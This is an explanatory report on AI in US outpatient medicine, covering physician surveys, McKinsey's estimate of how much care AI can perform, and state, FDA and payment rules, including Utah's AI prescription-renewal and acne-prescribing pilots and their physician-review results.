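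Over three-quarters of doctors said AI gave them an advantage in caring for patients, and they expected it to help most with diagnostic ability and efficiency. Still, 40% were equally excited and concerned, and 88% were at least mildly worried about losing skills, with those early in their careers more worried. Most accepted that patients would ask AI general questions about health and medications, but nearly half never wanted patients to use it to interpret radiology or pathology results. Kennedy's plan to have AI explain a full medical record on a patient's phone would include interpreting those results.

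Physicians' use of AI seems to have grown since the winter. In November 2026, more than half of physicians surveyed by Doximity, an online network for doctors, said they used AI daily. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that many used it to search the medical literature and make clinical decisions, although they worried about its accuracy and its effect on trainees. Doximity offers AI tools of its own, and its members may be more willing than other doctors to use AI. The survey also isn't directly comparable with the AMA's, which didn't ask how often doctors used AI at work.

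Doctors' enthusiasm doesn't extend to AI that works alone. eMarketer reports that in a survey by Sermo, another online network for physicians, 99% wanted physicians to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none thought AI should manage routine clinical decisions without oversight. eMarketer doesn't say how many physicians answered, and a result of zero would be much weaker evidence from 50 people than from 1,000.

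These surveys weaken the groups' complaint about setting physicians against technology. If talk of AI beating doctors were putting doctors off AI, their use of it would probably not have grown so quickly. Such talk might still lead doctors to use AI badly, for example by deferring to it for fear of seeming out of date. But researchers have to compare AI's results with those of doctors to find out whether it is safe for a task, so the complaint makes sense only if it is about rhetoric and not about research.

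### Who stands to gain

Doctors have a financial interest in the groups' conclusion. If AI could adjust a patient's blood pressure drugs without a physician, fewer people would pay a physician to do it. Doctors would also lose authority, since they now control access to most prescriptions and tests. The AMA has long opposed letting nurse practitioners treat patients without physician oversight, also citing patient safety, so a skeptic can argue that it objects to any competitor.

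The groups can reply that doctors have adopted AI quickly and that patients want a clinician who can overrule it. The second point is stronger, because doctors could adopt AI as an assistant out of self-interest. A tool that writes a doctor's notes saves time without taking patients away. Doctors who cared only about income would welcome AI assistants and reject care from AI alone. Doctors who cared only about safety and thought AI was not ready would do the same, so the surveys can't be used to determine doctors' motives.

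AI companies have at least as large an interest in the opposite conclusion. If it were malpractice to decide without AI, nearly every practicing doctor in the country would need a product like OpenAI's. Millon made his remark at a summit that OpenAI helped fund. Vinod Khosla and his son Neal have also invested in companies that would benefit if health systems followed their *JAMA* essay. Kennedy's interest is mainly political, since a machine that outperforms every doctor suits his campaign against medical authority.

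None of this shows that anyone is wrong, but a financial interest is a reason to check a claim and look for evidence its author left out. The physician groups and the companies both gave reasons to check. The groups did not mention how often doctors miss what matters in a patient's life, and Millon, in the remark Littrell quotes, did not mention how often AI's second opinions are wrong.

One way to test both sides is to ask what they would accept if the evidence went against them. The physician groups could name a result, such as fewer strokes in a large randomized trial, that would lead them to support AI-alone care for high blood pressure. OpenAI could offer to pay when a patient is injured because a doctor followed its model's advice.

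Statements against a speaker's interest also deserve more weight. Physicians have little to gain by exaggerating when they tell their own association that they expect AI to improve diagnosis. OpenAI also has little to gain by exaggerating when it warns that ChatGPT should not replace medical care, though the warning may help protect it in court.

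## McKinsey's estimate of how much outpatient care AI can perform

According to Landi, McKinsey asserted in a report issued the week Kennedy spoke that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care. Outpatient care is care without admission to a hospital, such as office and clinic visits. The one-sentence summary at the top of Landi's article doesn't specify whether the figure is a share of visits, doctors' hours, tasks or spending. It also gives no data, forecast or reason for the range, and doesn't mention whether a doctor would supervise the AI.

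Americans make roughly a billion visits to doctors' offices a year, so if McKinsey counted visits, AI could handle 160 to 220 million of them. If it counted doctors' time, AI could save about three or four minutes of a typical 19-minute primary care visit, and every patient might still see a doctor.

The estimate may come from "The AI-powered future of care," a recent article on McKinsey's *Insights on Healthcare* web page. The firm's summary begins "AI won't replace clinicians" and predicts better quality, easier access and changes to the workforce. If this is the source, McKinsey doesn't think health systems could do without 16% to 22% of their doctors.

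### How analysts make such estimates

Analysts usually divide a job into activities and judge how much of each one AI can do. They then weight those judgments by the time each activity takes, or by how often it occurs, and add them up. With time as the weight, AI's share of the job is

(*t*₁*a*₁ + *t*₂*a*₂ + …) / (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + …),

where *t* is the time an activity takes and *a* is the share of it that AI can do.

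The analyst's judgment matters most in choosing the values of *a*. In this invented example, a cautious analyst and a generous one assess the same 20-minute visit.

| Activity | Minutes | AI's share, cautious analyst | AI's share, generous analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | 3 | 50% | 80% |
| Asking about symptoms | 5 | 20% | 60% |
| Examining the patient | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Choosing a diagnosis and treatment | 3 | 0% | 50% |
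| Explaining and answering questions | 3 | 0% | 20% |
| Writing the note and orders | 3 | 50% | 90% |
| **Whole visit** | **20** | **20%** | **51%** |

The two analysts agree about how doctors spend their time, and neither makes an arithmetic mistake, but one result is more than twice the other. The cautious analyst might count only what AI has done reliably with real patients, while the generous one also counts good results on written cases. Even the generous analyst would have to conclude that AI can't complete this visit alone, because someone has to examine the patient.

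McKinsey's range is six percentage points wide. Its analysts may have had good evidence for a narrow range, or they may have varied a few assumptions and kept the rest fixed. A reader would need to see the list of activities and the score for each to tell which. The McKinsey Health Institute, the firm's nonprofit arm, has published a supplement explaining the method behind a different model, which covers current and future primary care. The institute offers those findings "as is" and without any warranty.

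Adding up activities also assumes that they can be separated. A doctor listening to a patient describe chest pain also notices whether the patient is short of breath. If AI asks the questions beforehand, the doctor may have to repeat some of them, which uses up part of the time saved. McKinsey recognizes this problem in its July 2026 article *The real future of work in healthcare*, which warns that isolated changes can reduce productivity and that gains depend on redesigning the work as a whole.

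### Why a share of visits is not a share of time

Suppose a group of clinics has 1,000 visits that take 20,000 minutes of doctors' time. Two hundred of the visits are simple and last 10 minutes each, and the other 800 last 22.5 minutes each. The simple visits are 20% of all visits but take 2,000 minutes, or 10% of doctors' time.

| What AI does | Visits in which the patient sees no doctor | Doctors' time saved |
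|---|---|---|
| Handles all 200 simple visits | 20% | 10% |
| Handles 160 simple visits and passes 40 to a doctor | 16% | 8% |
| Handles the same 160, but a doctor spends three minutes reviewing each | 16% | 5.6% |
| Does a fifth of the work in every visit | 0% | 20% |

An analyst could truthfully report both the first and last rows as "AI can perform 20% of outpatient care." But 200 patients never see a doctor in the first row, while every patient sees one in the last row and the doctors save twice as much time.

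The second row allows for cases that AI can't finish. In the study of 461 virtual visits that Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite, the AI's confidence was too low to make a recommendation in about a fifth of cases. The third row adds the time spent on oversight. At three minutes per visit, oversight uses up 30% of the time that AI saved on those 160 visits.

If AI handles all the simple visits, the average visit with a doctor lengthens from 20 minutes to 22.5, and doctors lose the short breaks from difficult cases that simple visits gave them. If AI instead does a fifth of the work in every visit, the average falls to 16 minutes, and the same doctors could see 1,250 patients instead of 1,000. A clinic with a long waiting list might prefer the second approach, even though no patient would get care from AI alone.

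Health systems have been introducing AI of this second kind. Tampa General Hospital and the company K Health plan to launch a virtual primary care service in early 2027 in which AI collects the patient's history and symptoms before each visit with a physician (Shryock, 2026, *Health systems turn to AI-enabled virtual primary care to close access gaps*). Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to use an Epic product that draws insights from patients' records for office visits (Hughes, 2026, *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*). Both could save doctors time, but doctors would still conduct every visit.

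### What AI can do and what it is used for

"Can perform" could mean that AI has done a task in a test, that it does the task safely with patients, or that a clinic could start using it now. The last meaning is the most demanding because the clinic needs patients who accept the service, an insurer willing to pay, and legal permission, which depends partly on the state.

The physicians' side makes a similar distinction. In a report with the AMA, the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) found that AI can perform strongly on clearly defined problems. In radiology, for example, diagnostic systems agree with specialists' readings 92% to 98% of the time. The two organizations add that healthcare will also change through regulation, payment, infrastructure and professional practice. Much outpatient care does not begin with a clearly defined problem, since a patient may come in about a sore knee and mention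 a more worrying symptom on the way out.

Surveys show that healthcare organizations' use of AI lags behind what it can do, although the size of the gap depends on how they define use. ICT&health's *KPMG* (2026) reports that only 2% of healthcare organizations have scaled AI, according to the consulting firm KPMG. But EMARKETER's *GenAI adoption reaches 50% of US healthcare orgs* reports that half of the US healthcare organizations in a McKinsey survey had implemented generative AI, including 52% of those that provide clinical care. A hospital where one department uses AI to draft notes could count as having implemented it without having scaled it. The most common use in the McKinsey survey was improving clinical productivity, but McKinsey didn't list the activities that included.

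Patients' preferences also limit what clinics can do. *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools* (Heath, 2026) describes a survey in which patients were open to doctors using AI for administrative tasks but less enthusiastic about using it for diagnosis. Morrissette and Pinto Basto (2025), who work for McKinsey's competitor Bain, found in *AI Is Still Far from Becoming the Doctor Patients Prefer* that patients prefer to see their own physician in person even for minor illnesses. But someone who would have to wait three weeks for that physician might well choose AI that is available immediately.

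### How the figure compares with other estimates

Three other estimates from McKinsey or its consultants measure different things.

Brookings (2025), a research organization in Washington, cites an estimate by the Harvard health economist David Cutler and three McKinsey consultants that AI could raise healthcare productivity by 5% to 10%. This estimate covers the whole health system, including hospitals and insurers, and is a forecast of what wider adoption could achieve, while the outpatient figure describes what AI can already do. Brookings also discusses obstacles to adoption, such as patients' fear of data leaks.

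McKinsey's July article gives much higher figures for paperwork. According to a summary by RCM Health Consultancy, a Toronto firm, the article found that administration accounts for 15% to 25% of healthcare spending and that AI could automate up to half of that work. If costs fell in proportion, this would save at most 7.5% to 12.5% of healthcare spending. This is close to the estimate Brookings cites, but McKinsey consultants worked on both, so the agreement is weak confirmation. McKinsey also reports productivity gains of up to 40% in billing and payment collection, based on "our experience" with such projects, but clients who hire a consulting firm to automate their billing are probably not typical.

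A week after the US estimate, McKinsey published one for Germany, this time in euros. *KI und Digitalisierung* (2026) valued the untapped potential of AI and other digital technology in German healthcare at €80 billion a year. AI alone could contribute €22.8 billion of that, or less than 30%.

| Estimate | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, US, September 2026 | Outpatient care that AI can already perform | 16% to 22% |
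| Cutler and three McKinsey consultants | Possible rise in productivity across US healthcare | 5% to 10% |
| McKinsey, July 2026 | Administrative work that AI could automate | Up to half |
| McKinsey, Germany, October 2026 | Yearly value that AI could add | €22.8 billion |

None of the other three can confirm or refute the outpatient figure. AI could perform a fifth of outpatient care and still raise the whole health system's productivity by only a few percent, because outpatient care is only part of the system and doctors would spend time checking the AI's work.

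*The next medical provider*, an article by the venture capital firm Primary, goes much further than McKinsey. The firm imagines a primary care physician who signs off on 200 AI-drafted encounters a day, sees only the three or four patients whose cases need a doctor, supervises eight AI visits at once, and is responsible for more than 12,000 people. At that ratio, about 28,000 doctors, a small fraction of the number now in primary care, could cover the whole US population.

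The time available for checking is the weak point. In an eight-hour day, four visits of ordinary length would leave the doctor about two minutes for each of the 200 encounters, and no time to supervise the eight live ones. Two minutes may be enough to renew a prescription, but not to find an old allergy letter in a 900-page record. In practice, this would be close to AI-alone care, with a doctor signing off.

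### McKinsey's interest in the answer

McKinsey advises health systems, insurers and governments. It says it supports the "full healthcare value chain" with data and analytics products that use AI. On its healthcare page, it tells industry leaders they must harness AI to avoid extinction. A report that AI can perform a fifth of outpatient care gives hospital executives a reason to hire consultants.

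McKinsey's commercial interest doesn't show whether its estimate is too high or too low. If the firm wanted only to attract clients, it could have chosen a more dramatic number. Many of those clients also employ doctors, which gives the firm a reason to add that AI won't replace clinicians.

McKinsey's financial forecasts are more restrained. In *What to expect in US healthcare in 2027 and beyond*, Patel and Singhal (2026) predict that productivity gains and redesigned, technology-based operations will raise providers' profit margins by up to one percentage point. Competition and lower prices could absorb some of the savings before they reach profits, but a one-point gain is still far from a transformation. They also predict that earnings in healthcare consulting will grow by 5% to 10% a year through 2030.

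### Whether AI should do the work without a doctor

People in the industry already disagreed about how health systems should use AI that can do part of a doctor's job. BCG, another of McKinsey's competitors, argues in *AI Won’t Fix Your Healthcare System. Redesigning It Will* that the most valuable AI "won't always have a human in the loop," because if a physician must approve each action, the physician's time still limits how many patients a health system can treat. In the third row of the table of visits, for example, reviewing the AI's work reduced the time saved from 8% to 5.6%.

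Supporters also point to costs. Patel and Singhal estimate that healthcare productivity fell by about 1% a year from 2019 to 2025, while productivity in the wider private economy grew by 2%. They cite data on community hospitals, so the decline may not apply to doctors' offices. In *‘We Can’t Afford All These Humans’*, Walker and Gorenstein (2026) interviewed Robert Wachter, who is cautiously optimistic that AI will bring a "golden age" of medicine but still has questions about the tools.

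Some executives want to go further. *AI is coming for primary care* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) quotes one from a wearables company who told an industry conference in November that AI could lead to "completely autonomous self-driving doctors." That month Oura, which makes smart rings that track heart rate and breathing, announced plans to buy Counsel Health, an AI-based primary care company.

Others expect AI to assist doctors for the foreseeable future. In *Replacement, augmentation, time* (2026), the healthcare investor Thomas Kluz calls it "an augmentation story." James Blum, the chief health information officer at University of Iowa Health Care, told HealthLeaders that everyone agrees there will always be a need for humans in the loop, but that "we clearly haven't been able to figure that out yet." BCG's position shows that not everyone agrees, but Blum is right that the details are unsettled.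 Keeping a human in the loop could mean that a doctor approves every prescription or only audits a sample each month.

A forecast in Axios' *Future of Health Care* falls between these views. Humans would stay involved in decisions for five years while automated systems take over tasks such as refilling prescriptions and interpreting routine lab results. Within a decade, regulators would approve systems that make clinical decisions on their own in "well-defined, lower-risk scenarios." The forecasters expect costs to fall only once insurers tie payment to patients' outcomes. Under the usual system of paying for each service, a clinic that uses AI to fit in more visits can bill for more visits.

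*AI Will Deliver Care to Billions* (2026), a note for investors from the financial data company PitchBook, likewise predicts that people will use more care in the near term and that costs will rise even faster. If people use more care, AI could perform as large a share of it as McKinsey estimates without reducing doctors' work. Suppose the clinics with 1,000 visits add an AI service, and it attracts 250 visits from people who would otherwise have stayed at home. AI would then perform 20% of all visits, and the doctors would still handle the original 1,000.

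## Whether AI may practise medicine without a doctor under US rules

In late 2026, AI generally cannot practice medicine in the United States without a licensed clinician, though Utah has begun to allow narrow exceptions. A company that wants to offer care by AI alone faces three sets of rules. States license clinicians, the FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device, and Medicare and private insurers decide what to pay for. Kennedy's department includes the FDA and CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, but it can't issue medical licenses.

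### What counts as practicing medicine

State laws generally define practicing medicine as diagnosing, treating or prescribing for a particular person's illness. Publishing general information doesn't count, so the publisher of a medical encyclopedia needs no license. Software that helps a clinician decide doesn't practice medicine either, as long as the clinician makes the decision.

| What the AI does | Is it practicing medicine? | Is it a medical device? |
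|---|---|---|
| Explains that a potassium result is above the normal range and what that can mean | Probably not, because this is general information about a test | Usually not |
| Tells the patient that kidney disease is the likely cause | Arguably, because an unlicensed person who did this for patients could be breaking the law | Yes, if the developer intends the product to diagnose disease |
| Renews the patient's blood pressure prescription | Yes, unless a licensed clinician makes the decision | Disputed |

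The hardest case is a chatbot that gives a user a likely diagnosis. Developers usually call such answers information and tell users to see a doctor, as OpenAI does when it says ChatGPT should not replace diagnosis. Doctronic, the company in Utah's first prescription pilot, describes a similar arrangement in the application attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026). Its chatbot discusses symptoms for free, and users can then pay $39 for a video visit with a licensed physician. Formally, only the physician practises medicine, but a user who accepts the chatbot's answer and never books the visit has received something very close to a diagnosis.

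Prescription renewals leave less room to argue over whether an AI is practising medicine, because a pharmacy then dispenses a drug. In *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the law firm Dinsmore identifies the main legal concern as the AI making clinical judgments and prescribing, which the law reserves for licensed professionals.

### State licensing

State legislatures decide who may practice medicine, and medical boards or licensing agencies enforce those rules. Federal law lets pharmacies dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a state-licensed practitioner.

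Utah has a "regulatory sandbox," which lets officials suspend enforcement of a state rule for one company's product while they study it. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, with at most two extensions, and the state can end it at any time, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office says such an agreement does not license AI companies to practice a profession. But Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that Utah is "giving something that is not human a medical license," whatever anyone calls it.

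A state can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) whether federal law lets an AI prescribe at all or allows only licensed humans to do so. Utah addresses this by putting a licensed physician's name on every prescription.

The named prescriber may be less accountable than they appear. The office says licensing standards for the named professionals are "untouched." But in its October 2025 agreement with Doctronic, the state promised not to enforce several unprofessional conduct rules against a provider whose only role is to be the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, but a physician would not risk discipline just for lending their name to renewals they have never seen.

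Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many such bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Slides from the State of Utah list physician licensure for AI among several long-term possibilities. Under that option, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency," and the licensing agency would police the AI afterward. In the slides, the state also asks for help evaluating about 40 new pilot proposals.

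Some states have restricted AI instead, especially in mental health. A 2025 Illinois law bars companies from offering therapy through AI and lets licensed therapists use it only for support, such as administrative work. Nevada passed a law the same year against marketing AI as able to provide mental healthcare. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed clinician.

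Congress could also intervene. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber only if the state authorized it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. Senator Ted Cruz's broader SANDBOX Act would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Both bills lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

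### FDA oversight of medical software

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions from this definition. To qualify, a program must advise a health professional, must not analyze medical images or signals, and must let the professional review the basis for its advice rather than rely mainly on the program. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, and a company's claim to it weakens as doctors become less involved.

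The FDA loosened its reading of the exemption in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a clinician one specific recommendation counted as a device. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. The change helps companies that sell diagnostic assistants to doctors, but it doesn't authorize AI to treat patients.

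The FDA can authorize AI that works alone, and it has done so for programs narrower than chatbots. In 2018, it authorized IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the image. In a trial of 900 patients, it detected about 87% of significant cases and correctly cleared about 90% of people without them. A chatbot's developer would have much more to test, because a chatbot can discuss any disease, while IDx-DR does one task with a checkable answer.

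In July 2026, an FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorized any AI chatbot. Doctronic's executives, who consider their AI part of the state-regulated practice of medicine, would not say whether they had sought permission. Their position has some basis, since Congress left regulating doctors to the states. But if a state waives its licensing rules because the prescriber is software, and the FDA declines to regulate the product because the software is practicing medicine, neither has required the evidence it would normally demand before patients use it.

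Only Congress can change the definition of a device, but the FDA can revise its guidance and decide which products to take action against. Kennedy therefore has considerable influence even without a new law. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* mentions that his department is also funding Advocate, a program at its health research agency to build AI that can help manage cardiovascular disease.

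### Payment

Medicare pays physicians and other professionals whom Congress has listed, such as nurse practitioners. AI is not on the list, so it can't enroll and bill for a visit. Medicare can pay for AI as a test or as part of a professional's service, and it has paid for autonomous eye screening for several years. Private insurers set their own policies, subject to state and federal insurance law.

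CMS can also test new ways of paying for care. In December 2025, it announced ACCESS, a ten-year experiment planned to start in July 2026. ACCESS pays participating organizations for results, such as better-controlled blood pressure, instead of for each visit. This gives companies a financial reason to use AI where a doctor's time would cost more. But participants must enroll in Medicare as providers and appoint a physician as clinical director, so a doctor is still responsible for the care ACCESS pays for.

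Companies can avoid much of this by charging patients directly. Doctronic's renewals cost $4, according to Dinsmore. At that price, a service can attract patients before any insurer covers it. The physician's name on the prescription also makes it easier for insurance to cover the drug itself.

### Utah's prescription renewal pilot

Doctronic's pilot began in January 2026. A patient verifies their identity and photographs a prescription label or pill bottle. The AI checks a national pharmacy database, asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs, and decides whether to renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the request to a physician. It can renew about 190 drugs for chronic conditions, but it can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

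The state planned the pilot in three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends renewals itself and a clinician reviews them soon afterward. In the third, clinicians check a random sample. The pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026, so its published results come from hybrid care rather than from AI working alone.

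Fierce Healthcare reports the first five months' results as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First physician wanted more information, but a second thought renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Renew | Neither physician thought renewal appropriate on the information available | 22 |
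| Pass to a physician | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Physician thought the AI overly cautious | 87 |

The 22 renewals matter most, because in the second phase they would reach a pharmacy before any doctor saw them. They weren't necessarily dangerous, since physicians who held back a renewal wanted things like confirmatory lab results, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. An earlier state update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, relays Doctronic's analyses of its disagreements with physicians, none of which was rated above "minor-to-moderate" risk. After about three months, the state had no reports of serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits.

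The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. The reviewers also judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If a patient's kidney function had worsened and neither the chat nor the pharmacy database showed it, the AI and the physician could agree and both be wrong.

Utah's medical licensing board worried about this kind of risk. On April 20, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after it started. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician still reviewed every renewal. That was a reasonable defense of the first phase, but the board objected to what would happen when the review stopped.

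The state removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative, from the pilot. Each group of drugs must now pass 250 physician-reviewed renewals before it can advance, whereas the original threshold was 250 for the whole pilot. The office and the board also set up a joint working group.

In May, the state considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain a patient's full medical record. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recommended encouraging this but not requiring it, partly because the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine lab monitoring. But the office also proposed requiring current lab results for several drugs on the list, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. If those drugs need lab results, the list excludes fewer risky renewals than the office assumed.

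The memorandum also proposed removing a clause in Doctronic's terms of service under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice," and a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

### AI that issues a first prescription

In October 2026, Nolla Health announced what it called the first state-authorized pilot in which AI issues initial prescriptions. Adults in Utah answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The AI can then diagnose mild or moderate acne and prescribe creams or gels from a fixed set of treatments. It can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer patients who are pregnant or have severe acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the starting price as $4.99 a month.

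Two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews each case afterward, at least weekly. In the last stage, physicians check 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

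Even if none of 500 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 170. A common rule of thumb estimates this upper limit by dividing three by the number of patients. That uncertainty is tolerable for acne creams, which rarely cause serious harm, but a similar pilot for blood thinners would need far more patients.

Utah has also approved a third refill service, August AI, and Expect Fitness's exercise program for pelvic floor problems. Neither had begun by early October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. Legion Health has a refill pilot for psychiatric drugs. Outside the sandbox, AI-based primary care companies such as Counsel Health still need licensed clinicians to diagnose and prescribe.

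### The AMA's position on licensing and FDA oversight

The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes letting AI provide care autonomously or hold a medical license. Its *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* reports that delegates adopted policies in June 2026 under which AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker." The AMA announced a further policy in November under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI." Its position conflicts directly with the Iowa and Idaho bills and with Utah's idea of a digital residency.

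In October, the American Medical Association also proposed risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI in medicine, which includes LLMs. Under such a system, regulators require more evidence for products whose errors could do more harm. The FDA already sorts devices into three classes on this principle. A program that drafts appointment reminders would need little or no review, while one that adjusts blood thinner doses would need a lot. Device makers can accept the principle too, since their trade group objects to burdens imposed regardless of risk, so the disagreement will be over which products count as risky.

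The two AMA policies fit together because treating AI as a device lets the FDA decide whether it works and a licensed physician decide when to use it, while an AI with its own license would need no physician. The AMA has a good argument that medical licenses were designed for people, who train for years, pass exams and can lose their livelihoods. But Bressman, who does not oppose AI prescribing, wants AI to meet standards about as rigorous as those for doctors, and a state could write such standards for software. The AMA's approach also relies heavily on the FDA, which has indicated that it plans to be hands-off under the current administration.

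### Whether requiring a doctor leaves people without care

The best argument against the AMA's position is that many people have no doctor to supervise the AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites estimates that 9.7% to 25% of US adults, and 22.1% of adults in Utah, have no primary care provider. In its application, Doctronic says all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. For someone who can't get an appointment, the alternative to AI may be no treatment. The office also links missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year, though no single service could prevent most of them.

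The office also points out that in ordinary renewals, a covering clinician may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent lab results. In most states, pharmacists can give an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber. Requiring Doctronic to have a full record would hold it to a higher standard than these clinicians and pharmacists.

Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical board, replies that he often finds a patient's history has changed after six months. A blood thinner that was safe in January can be dangerous by July if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer. The office accepts part of this, acknowledging that missing information matters most in chronic disease. An emergency refill is also usually a stopgap, while Doctronic can renew a prescription for 90 days.

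Whether AI renewals do more good than harm depends on who uses the service. Suppose 1,000 people request a renewal, and 100 of them would go without their drug if they had to see a doctor. If going without would harm 5 of those 100, AI does more good than harm as long as it causes fewer than five injuries that a doctor would have prevented. If only 10 of the 1,000 would have gone without, at the same rate of harm, even one such injury would outweigh the benefit. The state doesn't yet know which case is closer to the truth, and it acknowledges in its memorandum an unknown selection bias in who uses the pilot.

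Renewals also make a weak case for access because every Doctronic renewal requires an earlier prescription from a licensed clinician. The pilot can therefore help someone who has lost their doctor but not someone who never had one. Doctronic also offers video visits, so for some patients the choice is between a $4 renewal and a $39 visit. The difference matters for a person on several drugs, but the state could subsidize the visit, or doctors could write longer prescriptions. Annual refills can save physicians two hours a day, according to an AMA article that Doctronic cites in its own application.

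Nolla's pilot can reach people who have never seen a doctor about their skin, but untreated mild acne is seldom dangerous. None of the pilots Utah describes lets AI diagnose high blood pressure or diabetes and start treatment. Going without a doctor is most dangerous for people with these conditions, but a wrong decision by AI could also seriously harm them.
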